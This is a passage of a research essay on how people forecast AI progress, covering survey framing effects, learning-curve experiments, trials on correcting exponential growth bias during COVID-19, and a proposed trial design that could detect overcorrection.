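Some of that gap may come from how the researchers processed the answers. They fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers. In the fixed-probability version, a person states the 50% year directly. In the other version, someone might answer 10% for 10 years, 20% for 20 years and 35% for 50 years. The 50% year then lies beyond the last answer, so the estimate of it depends on which curve the researchers chose.

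Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tried to avoid this problem. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would exist that has experiences, such as seeing or feeling pain. A gamma distribution often can't pass through three answers, so they tried a series of more flexible curves on each person's answers until one matched. They left 109 people out of this part of the analysis because no curve matched their answers. The wording of the question didn't significantly change the 50% dates, but it did change the steepness of the average curve.

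| Year | Average probability, fixed dates | Average probability, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| 2034 | 38% | 28% |
| 2050 | 50% | 53% |
| 2100 | 65% | 77% |

A researcher who used only the fixed-probability version would conclude that people expect a fairly sharp transition around mid-century, while one who used only fixed dates would find a much more gradual rise. The results differ at the late end because the fixed-probability version didn't allow people to answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that such a system would never exist. That limits the chance that it ever will to 75%, yet the public's median answer for the year the chance reaches 90% was 2075.

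The description of the event can matter even more than the form of the question. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they couldn't explain the gap. People who were asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem more distant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

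Even a perfectly worded probability question would not reveal which curve a person has in mind. Suppose someone is certain that the index will rise in a straight line from 10, but thinks the yearly gain is equally likely to be 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30. The index will reach 100 after 18, 9, 6, 4.5 or 3 years. The probability that it has reached 100 is 20% by year 3, 60% by year 6, 80% by year 9 and 100% by year 18. Plotted over time, these probabilities rise quickly and then flatten, although the person expects a straight line in every case. Someone who expects a single jump at an unknown date could give the same probabilities. To learn about the shape of progress, researchers have to ask how high a measure will be at different dates.

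### How people picture a beginner's progress

The closest model for a direct test comes from the psychology of skill. For *Thinking about doing*, the psychologists Zhang, McDougle and Leonard invented a computer game, Lollitoss, so that nobody could have practised it. A lollipop slides across the bottom of the screen. The player stops it with one key, then holds down another to toss it at a target. The ideal hold is about 1.4 seconds, and a hold shorter than 1.1 seconds or longer than 1.7 misses the target completely.

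Fifty American adults tossed 50 lollipops each, and the researchers measured how far every toss landed from the centre. They then fitted two formulas to each player's errors, where n is the number of the toss:

error = c + b·n

error = a·e^(−b·n) + c

The first is a straight line. In the second, the error shrinks quickly at the start and levels off at c, the player's remaining inaccuracy.

Two other groups of 50, who had never played, predicted how a beginner would do. One group clicked on the spot where they thought each toss would land. The other used sliders to give the chance that the toss would land in each of four regions, from the bullseye to outside the board. Both groups predicted 19 of the 50 tosses: three in a row at six points in the game, and the last one.

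| Group | People better described by the exponential |
|---|---|
| Real players | 44 of 49 |
| Predictions by clicking | 37 of 49 |
| Predictions with sliders | 40 of 49 |

(In each group, the exponential formula could not be fitted to one person's data.)

The people who clicked were right about the general shape but wrong about the numbers. On a game window of 640 by 1,000 pixels, they imagined a beginner whose error fell from about 179 to near 26, while the real players' error fell from 363 to 79. The imagined beginner also learned more slowly. According to the average fitted rates, the part of the error that practice can remove shrank by about 27% with each imagined toss, compared with 38% for real ones. Anyone who had asked only about the tenth toss would have seen a wrong forecast and could easily have concluded that people had the wrong shape in mind.

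The paper concludes that people are "surprisingly good at exponential thinking", which seems to contradict decades of research on exponential growth bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their task was easier because participants predicted specific tosses, whereas people in a classic experiment had to judge how much of the time had passed before duckweed filled a pond. The curves also differ. The error in Lollitoss falls while the duckweed grows, and Timmers and Wagenaar found that people handle falling series much better than rising ones. Someone could therefore predict the Lollitoss curve perfectly and still badly underestimate a quantity that doubles every year.

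Comparing two formulas also can't show that people imagined a smooth curve. Someone might expect a beginner to miss by 200 on the first three tosses, suddenly get the hang of it, and miss by 50 on all the rest. Over the experiment's 19 tosses, a decaying exponential fitted to these predictions leaves less than a seventh of the squared error that a straight line does. The analysis would count this person as thinking exponentially, because it didn't test a step function.

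Steps are a realistic possibility, since real learning often includes them. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes Donner and Hardy's study of individual learning curves on four tasks. Some curves were smooth, while others were best described as broken at one, two or three points. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) also notes that individuals often improve in stages separated by plateaus, and that researchers still disagree about the best formula for the overall curve.

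Zhang and colleagues also removed participants whose predictions showed no improvement, following a rule they had announced in advance. The rule excluded four people in the clicking group and 13 of the 63 recruited for the sliders. It is reasonable for a game, because someone who expects no learning has probably misunderstood the task or isn't paying attention, but in a study of AI it would exclude people who sincerely expect progress to stall.

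Human practice is only an analogue for technological progress. Most adults have learned dozens of skills and have seen the whole curve many times, from the first clumsy attempts to the point where practice stops helping. Few have followed a technology that closely. A player also stays the same person throughout and can't do better than hit dead centre. AI systems, by contrast, replace one another, companies can spend ten times as much on the next one, and some measures of AI performance have no upper limit. So someone who expects a beginner to level off after 20 tosses may not expect the same of computers.

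### A direct test for AI

A search found no study that uses people's own forecasts to compare smooth, thresholded and step models of progress in computers or AI. A related randomised study, *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), is under way. Fossett registered it with colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern to study beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. The researchers are keeping the design and outcomes secret from participants, and the registration contains no results. The planned end date was 30 September 2026.

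Researchers could adapt the Lollitoss method to fill the gap. They would use two measures, one without an upper limit, such as METR's time horizon, and one with a limit, such as the percentage of questions right on a fixed test. They would first tell every respondent the current level and recent history of each measure, then ask for forecasts at many dates.

Both measures are necessary because someone who thinks AI's ability rises steadily should expect an exponential on the time horizon and an S-curve on the test. Someone who draws a straight line on both is probably doing so out of habit, whatever the numbers are. Someone who forecasts 120% on the test has overlooked the 100% limit, a mistake about the scale that forecasts of the time horizon would not reveal.

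The next step is to fit five curves to each person's answers: linear, exponential, logistic, thresholded and step. The thresholded curve can be a logistic one that stays at its starting level until some date T. All five must be fitted on the same scale, preferably logarithms for the time horizon and log-odds for the test. Otherwise the largest forecasts dominate the fit, as the latest models did when Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data.

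More flexible formulas fit better even when they are wrong, so the comparison needs a penalty. Ge and colleagues had so few AI models to work with that they judged their curves only by how closely they matched the data used to fit them, which includes no such penalty. Zhang and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion, which does. The version for small samples is

score = N·ln(S/N) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1)

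where N is the number of forecasts, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of unknowns, including one for the amount of noise. The formula with the lowest score wins. The last two terms are the penalty, and they depend heavily on how many forecasts each person gives.

| Shape | Unknowns | Penalty, 7 forecasts | Penalty, 10 forecasts | Penalty, 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or exponential | 3 | 14 | 10 | 7.5 |
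| Logistic or step | 4 | 28 | 16 | 10.7 |
| Thresholded S-curve | 5 | 70 | 25 | 14.3 |

With seven forecasts, a thresholded S-curve would be chosen over a straight line only if its squared error were about one three-thousandth of the line's, so a study with so few forecasts would almost never detect it. With ten forecasts, its error must be less than a quarter of the line's, and with 20, about 71%. Twenty forecasts on each measure is a lot to ask of participants, but those in Lollitoss made 19.

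Which dates a researcher asks about matters as much as how many. Suppose people's answers typically differ by about 20% from what their own curve implies, and a researcher choosing between two shapes picks the one nearer to the answer. The figures below show how often that choice would be wrong for the index.

| Shapes to tell apart | Wrong in year 2 | Wrong in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and exponential | 24% | 0.2% |
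| Linear and logistic, ceiling of 100 | 32% | 16% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100, and exponential | 40% | 3% |

Answers for year 2 are nearly useless for telling the S-curve from the exponential, because a researcher relying on them would be wrong almost as often as someone tossing a coin, who would be wrong 50% of the time. By year 4 the exponential stands out clearly, but a later date doesn't always help. In year 8 the straight line is at 90 and the S-curve at about 99, and a researcher trying to tell them apart would be wrong 41% of the time, because the line is about to cross the curve. The forecasts should therefore cover the whole period, with several in the years when the shapes are furthest apart.

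The 20% is only an assumption. Researchers could measure the noise by asking some respondents the same questions again a few weeks later. A longer interval wouldn't work because people might change their minds. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, 49 researchers answered the same question in 2016 and 2019. The 50% date for machines that outperform people moved from 2062 to 2076, and nobody can tell how much of that change was noise.

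Researchers should also fit the curves person by person, because an average can have a shape that nobody has in mind. If half of the respondents extend the index in a straight line and the other half keep doubling it, the average forecasts for years 1 to 4 are 20, 35, 60 and 105. After the first year these grow by about 74% a year, so the average looks like a forecast from people who understand exponential growth but slightly underestimate the rate. If everyone expects a jump but each person expects it in a different year, the average rises smoothly.

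AI forecasts vary enough for this to matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

A mixture model allows for such differences. It assumes that the population contains unknown shares of people with each shape in mind, and gives the probability of one person's set of answers as

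P(answers) = w₁·P(answers | linear) + w₂·P(answers | exponential) + …

with one term for every shape. The weights w add up to 1, and the researcher looks for those that make everyone's answers most probable. Someone whose forecasts fit two shapes equally well then counts partly towards each, which is more honest than forcing a choice. The model should include one more group, for people who fill in round numbers that follow no curve at all. If that group turns out to be large, many people have no particular shape in mind until somebody asks them for one.

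Before surveying anyone, the researchers could test the whole procedure on simulated answers from imaginary people whose curves they know. If it labelled a third of those who expect a jump as expecting an S-curve, the researchers would need to ask for more forecasts or choose better dates.

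## Whether people's picture of progress can be corrected

Most of the evidence on how to correct mistakes in people's forecasts comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments needed people to understand how quickly cases could multiply. Fewer trials have dealt with AI, and in most of them researchers tried to change people's worries or political views, not their forecasts.

### Warnings and small steps

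In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested two short corrections on Americans recruited online (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). In one experiment, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that US cases were doubling every three days. All participants then estimated the number of cases on each day of the past week. The warning made people's estimates rise more steeply towards the end of the week, as actual cases had, but it removed only part of the error.

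In the other experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. One group answered directly. The other first estimated the number on four dates in between, three days apart, so each step required a single doubling. This group's final estimates were 173% higher on average. In both experiments, the corrected group was also more supportive of social distancing.

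In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the second experiment with 124 German politics students. The students read that US cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, and estimated how many there would be 15 days later. Those who were told to keep doubling the number every three days, and who had space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142% higher than the rest.

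The original effect may be somewhat inflated. When Jäckle and Ettensperger re-examined the American data, they found that many participants had given implausibly high numbers at the first step. They suspect that 10% to 15% had not read the question properly or had answered at random. Careless answers can be far too high but can't fall below zero, so they raise the average.

The German students' political views changed less than their estimates. The lesson significantly raised approval of only one of four measures against the virus, limits on social contact (p = 0.04). If the lesson had no effect on any of the four, and the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 14% of the time.

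### Doubling times and dates

Describing growth differently can help people estimate it, even without a lesson. The Swiss students who heard about epidemics growing by 9% and 26% a day were part of a larger experiment, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020). In it, 459 students answered questions about these two epidemics. Some were told the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time (eight days for the slower epidemic, three for the faster). Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, while others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The table shows how many underestimated the growth, by giving too few cases or too long a wait.

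| Told | Asked for | Fast epidemic | Slow epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 65% |
| Doubling time | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 41% |
| Growth rate | Time to a million cases | 42% | 54% |
| Doubling time | Time to a million cases | 21% | 28% |

For the fast epidemic, the median estimate of cases rose from 15,000 to 256,000 when students were told the doubling time. That was still only a quarter of the correct figure of about a million. Schonger and Sele report that 91% of these students nevertheless thought most other participants' answers were too low.

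When students estimated the time instead, the median answer for the fast epidemic was exactly right, at 30 days. Some may have just guessed a month. But among those who knew the doubling time, the median for the slow epidemic was also right, at 80 days, which is a much less obvious guess.

People who misjudge the growth rate also make smaller errors when asked about time than when asked about the number of cases. Someone who imagines the fast epidemic growing at half its true pace will expect it to reach a million cases in 60 days instead of 30, which is wrong by a factor of two. If asked for the number of cases after 30 days, the same person will say about 31,000, which is wrong by a factor of 32.

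The percentages in the table include only underestimates, so a group that greatly overestimated growth would score a perfect 0%. For the slow epidemic, students who knew the doubling time gave a median estimate of 15,000 cases, slightly above the correct 13,000.

The same change of format would be easy for AI. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21% a month, and the doubling time is probably the better figure to give people. They could then estimate when the horizon will go from one working week to four, instead of estimating how long it will be in seven months. But a doubling time also suggests that the doubling will continue, which nobody can promise.

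### Logarithmic graphs

On a logarithmic graph, the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000, because both are multiplications by ten. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. METR's time horizons should be easier to forecast from a logarithmic graph if readers understand the scale.

Many people misread logarithmic graphs. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's deaths up to 18 April 2020, half on a logarithmic scale and half on an ordinary one, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports that 84% of those with the ordinary graph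 answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The rise in the earlier week was smaller, but it looks taller on a logarithmic scale because deaths were multiplying faster then. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

The logarithmic graph also made forecasts worse. People who saw it expected 71,250 deaths a week later, while the others expected 63,429. The actual figure was 54,256. Since 39,014 people had already died, the first group forecast more than twice the true increase and the second about 1.6 times. Both groups overestimated growth, whereas people usually underestimate it.

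Logarithmic graphs did better in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, where the researchers explained the scale beforehand. Participants saw the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and forecast day 30. For the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, forecasts from logarithmic graphs were nearly correct, while those from ordinary graphs were too low. The advantage shrank as growth got faster. For the three fastest epidemics, the logarithmic graph clearly beat an ordinary graph only when the ordinary graph's axis extended far above the data.

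In both experiments, the logarithmic graph tended to raise forecasts. This made them more accurate for epidemics still growing by more than 20% a day, but less accurate for US deaths, which grew by only about 5% a day in the week people were forecasting.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found both effects in 95 Lithuanian students. 86% read a value correctly off the ordinary graph, compared with 42% off the logarithmic one. But when asked which of two countries' outbreaks a third would follow, 60% were right with the ordinary graph and 96% with the logarithmic one. When forecasting a number, students guessed too low with the ordinary graph and too high with the logarithmic one.

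A two-slide lesson reduced these errors, especially among computer science students. Their average forecast from the ordinary graph rose from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640, while language students' average rose from 282 to 406. However, every student took the lesson, so there was no comparison group, and the graphs they saw afterwards had extra labels and gridlines. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the clearer graphs or from seeing the same questions twice.

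The scale seems to matter less for political opinions. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, a simple comparison of the two groups shows no significant difference in any of the policy views. Differences appear only after adjusting statistically for other answers, including how well people understood the graph, and they are hard to interpret because the scale itself had changed that understanding. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians one of the two graphs or no graph. All three groups gave nearly the same answers about how much they supported confinement and when they expected it to end.

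### Telling people a date for AI

The best-known trial about AI timelines gave people a forecast date but didn't show them a curve of progress. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast.

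People who had read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner than the fourth group did. As a whole, these readers were also a little more concerned about technological unemployment, but no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading a forecast with an earlier date rather than a later one generally made no difference to people's concern or policy views, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

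Oddly, taken individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than the forecasts with earlier dates. But when one forecast's effect is statistically significant and two others narrowly miss, the three effects may be almost the same.

This trial tested whether people believe an announced date and whether the date changes what they want from government. It couldn't test whether they understand how AI improves, because steady progress, repeated doubling or a sudden jump could all produce the predicted result by 2030. Someone who ignored the date may have understood exponential growth poorly or distrusted the unnamed experts. Those who doubted the 2026 date had good reason to, since the year is nearly over and AI has not replaced workers on anything like the predicted scale.

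The weak effect on policy views is consistent with an earlier finding by Zhang. In three experiments, making people more aware of automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (Berkman Klein Center, *No Rage Against Machines*, 2019).

Arguments about consequences seem to have more effect than dates do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political statement about AI and automation, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading an invented pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and reading an invented optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

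### Demonstrations and debates

Showing people what AI can do is a more direct way to correct an outdated view of the present. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Anelli and co-authors in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This method is promising for correcting forecasts too, because workers can judge what they see instead of relying on a general claim about AI. But seeing AI succeed at one task may lead people to trust it with others it can't do, as happened with the calculus example in Vafa and colleagues' work.

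A live debate at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 changed some minds about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

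Of the 89 people matched across both surveys, 29 gave a higher probability afterwards, six a lower one and 54 the same. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, so the median's move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range makes the effect look larger than it was. Newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the topic did so, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of them lowered theirs.

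The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answered right after hearing the argument, so some may have felt they ought to agree, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. The survey questions covered danger, not the pace of progress, so a person could raise their estimate of the danger without changing any forecast of what AI will be able to do. Newcomers became much more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, although they had no way to learn from the event whether their new estimates were better.

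Another trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), has not yet posted results. Bottan and Preuss planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics video. The trial tests how economic knowledge affects people's views of AI and does not involve growth curves.

No published trial appears to have shown people a graph of AI's progress, had them use AI for a period, or given them forecasting practice with feedback, and then checked whether their AI forecasts came true. Practice is probably the best of these to try first. In the tournament that identified the superforecasters, a short training in probability improved the accuracy of participants randomly assigned to it. The tournament's questions were mostly about world politics, though, where exponential growth is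 rare.

### A remedy for each error

The trials suggest that different mistakes need different remedies. Someone who is wrong about what AI can do now needs information that is at most a few months old. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a figure from six months ago is too low by a factor of about three.

When people know the present level but underestimate how fast it will grow, the methods with the best record of correcting them are describing growth in doubling times and breaking it into small steps. Both are easy to use in a survey. However, the evidence comes from epidemics that doubled within days, and people may find it harder to imagine five doublings spread over a year and a half.

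Misread scales need a different remedy. Log-odds would correct the mistake of treating every percentage point as equal, but they are unlikely to help a public that struggles with logarithmic graphs. Failure rates are simpler, because a fall from one in five to one in fifty is easier to recognise as a large improvement than the same change expressed as a rise in a test score from 80% to 98%. Task lengths are also easy to picture, as long as people know that they measure how long a person would take. A logarithmic graph of time horizons could have an axis labelled "one minute", "one hour", "one day" and "one week", with an ordinary graph beside it. Nobody has tested these formats on forecasts of AI.

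Little is known about how to help people who understand the growth but refuse to accept where it leads. Letting them choose the growth rate doesn't seem to be enough, since Meikle and Bonner's participants resisted unwelcome implications of rates they had predicted themselves. The pandemic experiments are more encouraging, because people supported social distancing more after seeing how fast cases could grow, even though it was unpleasant.

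Battiston and colleagues also found that people who began with a positive view of AI and automation were more affected by the pessimistic statement, and those with a negative view by the optimistic one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply rejected whatever they disliked. But the experiment measured political views rather than forecasts, and someone can want protection from job losses without expecting them soon. A sensible precaution in surveys of forecasts would be to ask what AI will be able to do before mentioning jobs or human extinction.

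### When the correction goes too far

In their warning, Lammers and colleagues said that the number of US cases "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". The German students worked with the same rule. Starting from 50,000 cases on 25 March 2020, that rule gives 1.6 million by 9 April. The actual count was under half a million. A student who did the arithmetic perfectly was wrong by a factor of more than three, and someone with a strong exponential growth bias could easily have come closer.

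The warning still had value, since it was meant to get people to stay at home, and cases slowed partly because they did. But a lesson in doubling can make it easy to confuse a forecast of 1.6 million cases if nothing changes with an unconditional one. The same applies to AI, where the doubling depends on investment, chips and research that may not keep growing, and where specialists disagree about when growth will slow.

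Computer chips are an example of both outcomes. Intel's first Pentium processors ran at up to 66 million cycles a second in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, a doubling about every two years. At that pace, processors would have passed 100 billion cycles a second by 2014. They were running at about 4 billion, because faster chips had become too hot. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. Someone taught to expect exponential growth everywhere would have been right about the transistors but would have overestimated the speed by a factor of about 30.

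A trial that measures only whether forecasts rise or dates move earlier would miss this kind of harm. Suppose people forecast ten years of growth for two technologies, one of which then grows 16-fold while the other only doubles and levels off. Before a lesson, they expect both to grow fivefold. After it, they expect both to grow 16-fold.

| | Technology that grows 16-fold | Technology that doubles and stops |
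|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 3.2 times too low | 2.5 times too high |
| After the lesson | Correct | 8 times too high |

The lesson only taught people to give higher numbers. Measured in doublings, their errors on the two technologies were 1.7 and 1.3 before the lesson, and 0 and 3 afterwards. The total is 3 either way, but if the errors are squared, which gives large ones more weight, the forecasts became about twice as bad. A researcher who tested only the first technology would report a complete success.

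### A trial that could detect overcorrection

A better trial would score forecasts against what happened, both for technologies that kept growing and for technologies that stopped growing. Researchers could randomly assign people to five groups and give each group a lesson of the same length.

| Group | Lesson |
|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated topic |
| Current abilities | Recent demonstrations of what AI can and can't do |
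| Doubling | Doubling times and forecasts in small steps |
| Scales | Failure rates, task lengths and logarithmic graphs |
| Growth and limits | The doubling lesson, plus practice with feedback on growth that continued and growth that stopped |

About 400 people per group, or 2,000 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups.

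Everyone would then forecast the later years of real historical records from the earlier ones. The researchers should hide the technologies' names so that nobody can answer from memory. For some records, they could add a short note about known physical limits, since real forecasters would have that information. A set of records made up mostly of successes would favour the doubling lesson, and a set of failures would favour caution. To avoid influencing the result through their choice of records, the researchers could draw them at random from a large collection, such as the cost records for 62 technologies that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used. They could also include processor speeds in every test, as an example of a technology that levelled off.

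People would also answer questions about AI that resolve after three, six and 12 months. Their results would show whether a lesson carries over to AI, but they aren't enough to judge the trial by, because the answers mostly depend on a single trend. If AI progress speeds up during that year, the group with the highest forecasts will look best, even if its members learned nothing about curves.

For forecasts of quantities, the researchers would measure the error in doublings, so that a forecast of double the true figure counts the same as a forecast of half. They would also ask people for a range that they are 80% sure contains the true figure. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain it about 16 times out of 20. If a lesson makes people narrow their ranges until only 10 out of 20 contain it, they have become overconfident, even if their central forecasts improved. On yes-or-no questions,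 events that people call 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time.

The most informative comparison would be between forecasts for technologies that kept growing and forecasts for those that stopped growing. If a lesson raises both by the same factor, people have learned to be more optimistic about growth in general, but if it raises only the forecasts for the growing technologies, they have learned something about telling the two kinds apart. The researchers should test everyone again six months later with new records, because the trials described here measured their effects in a single sitting.
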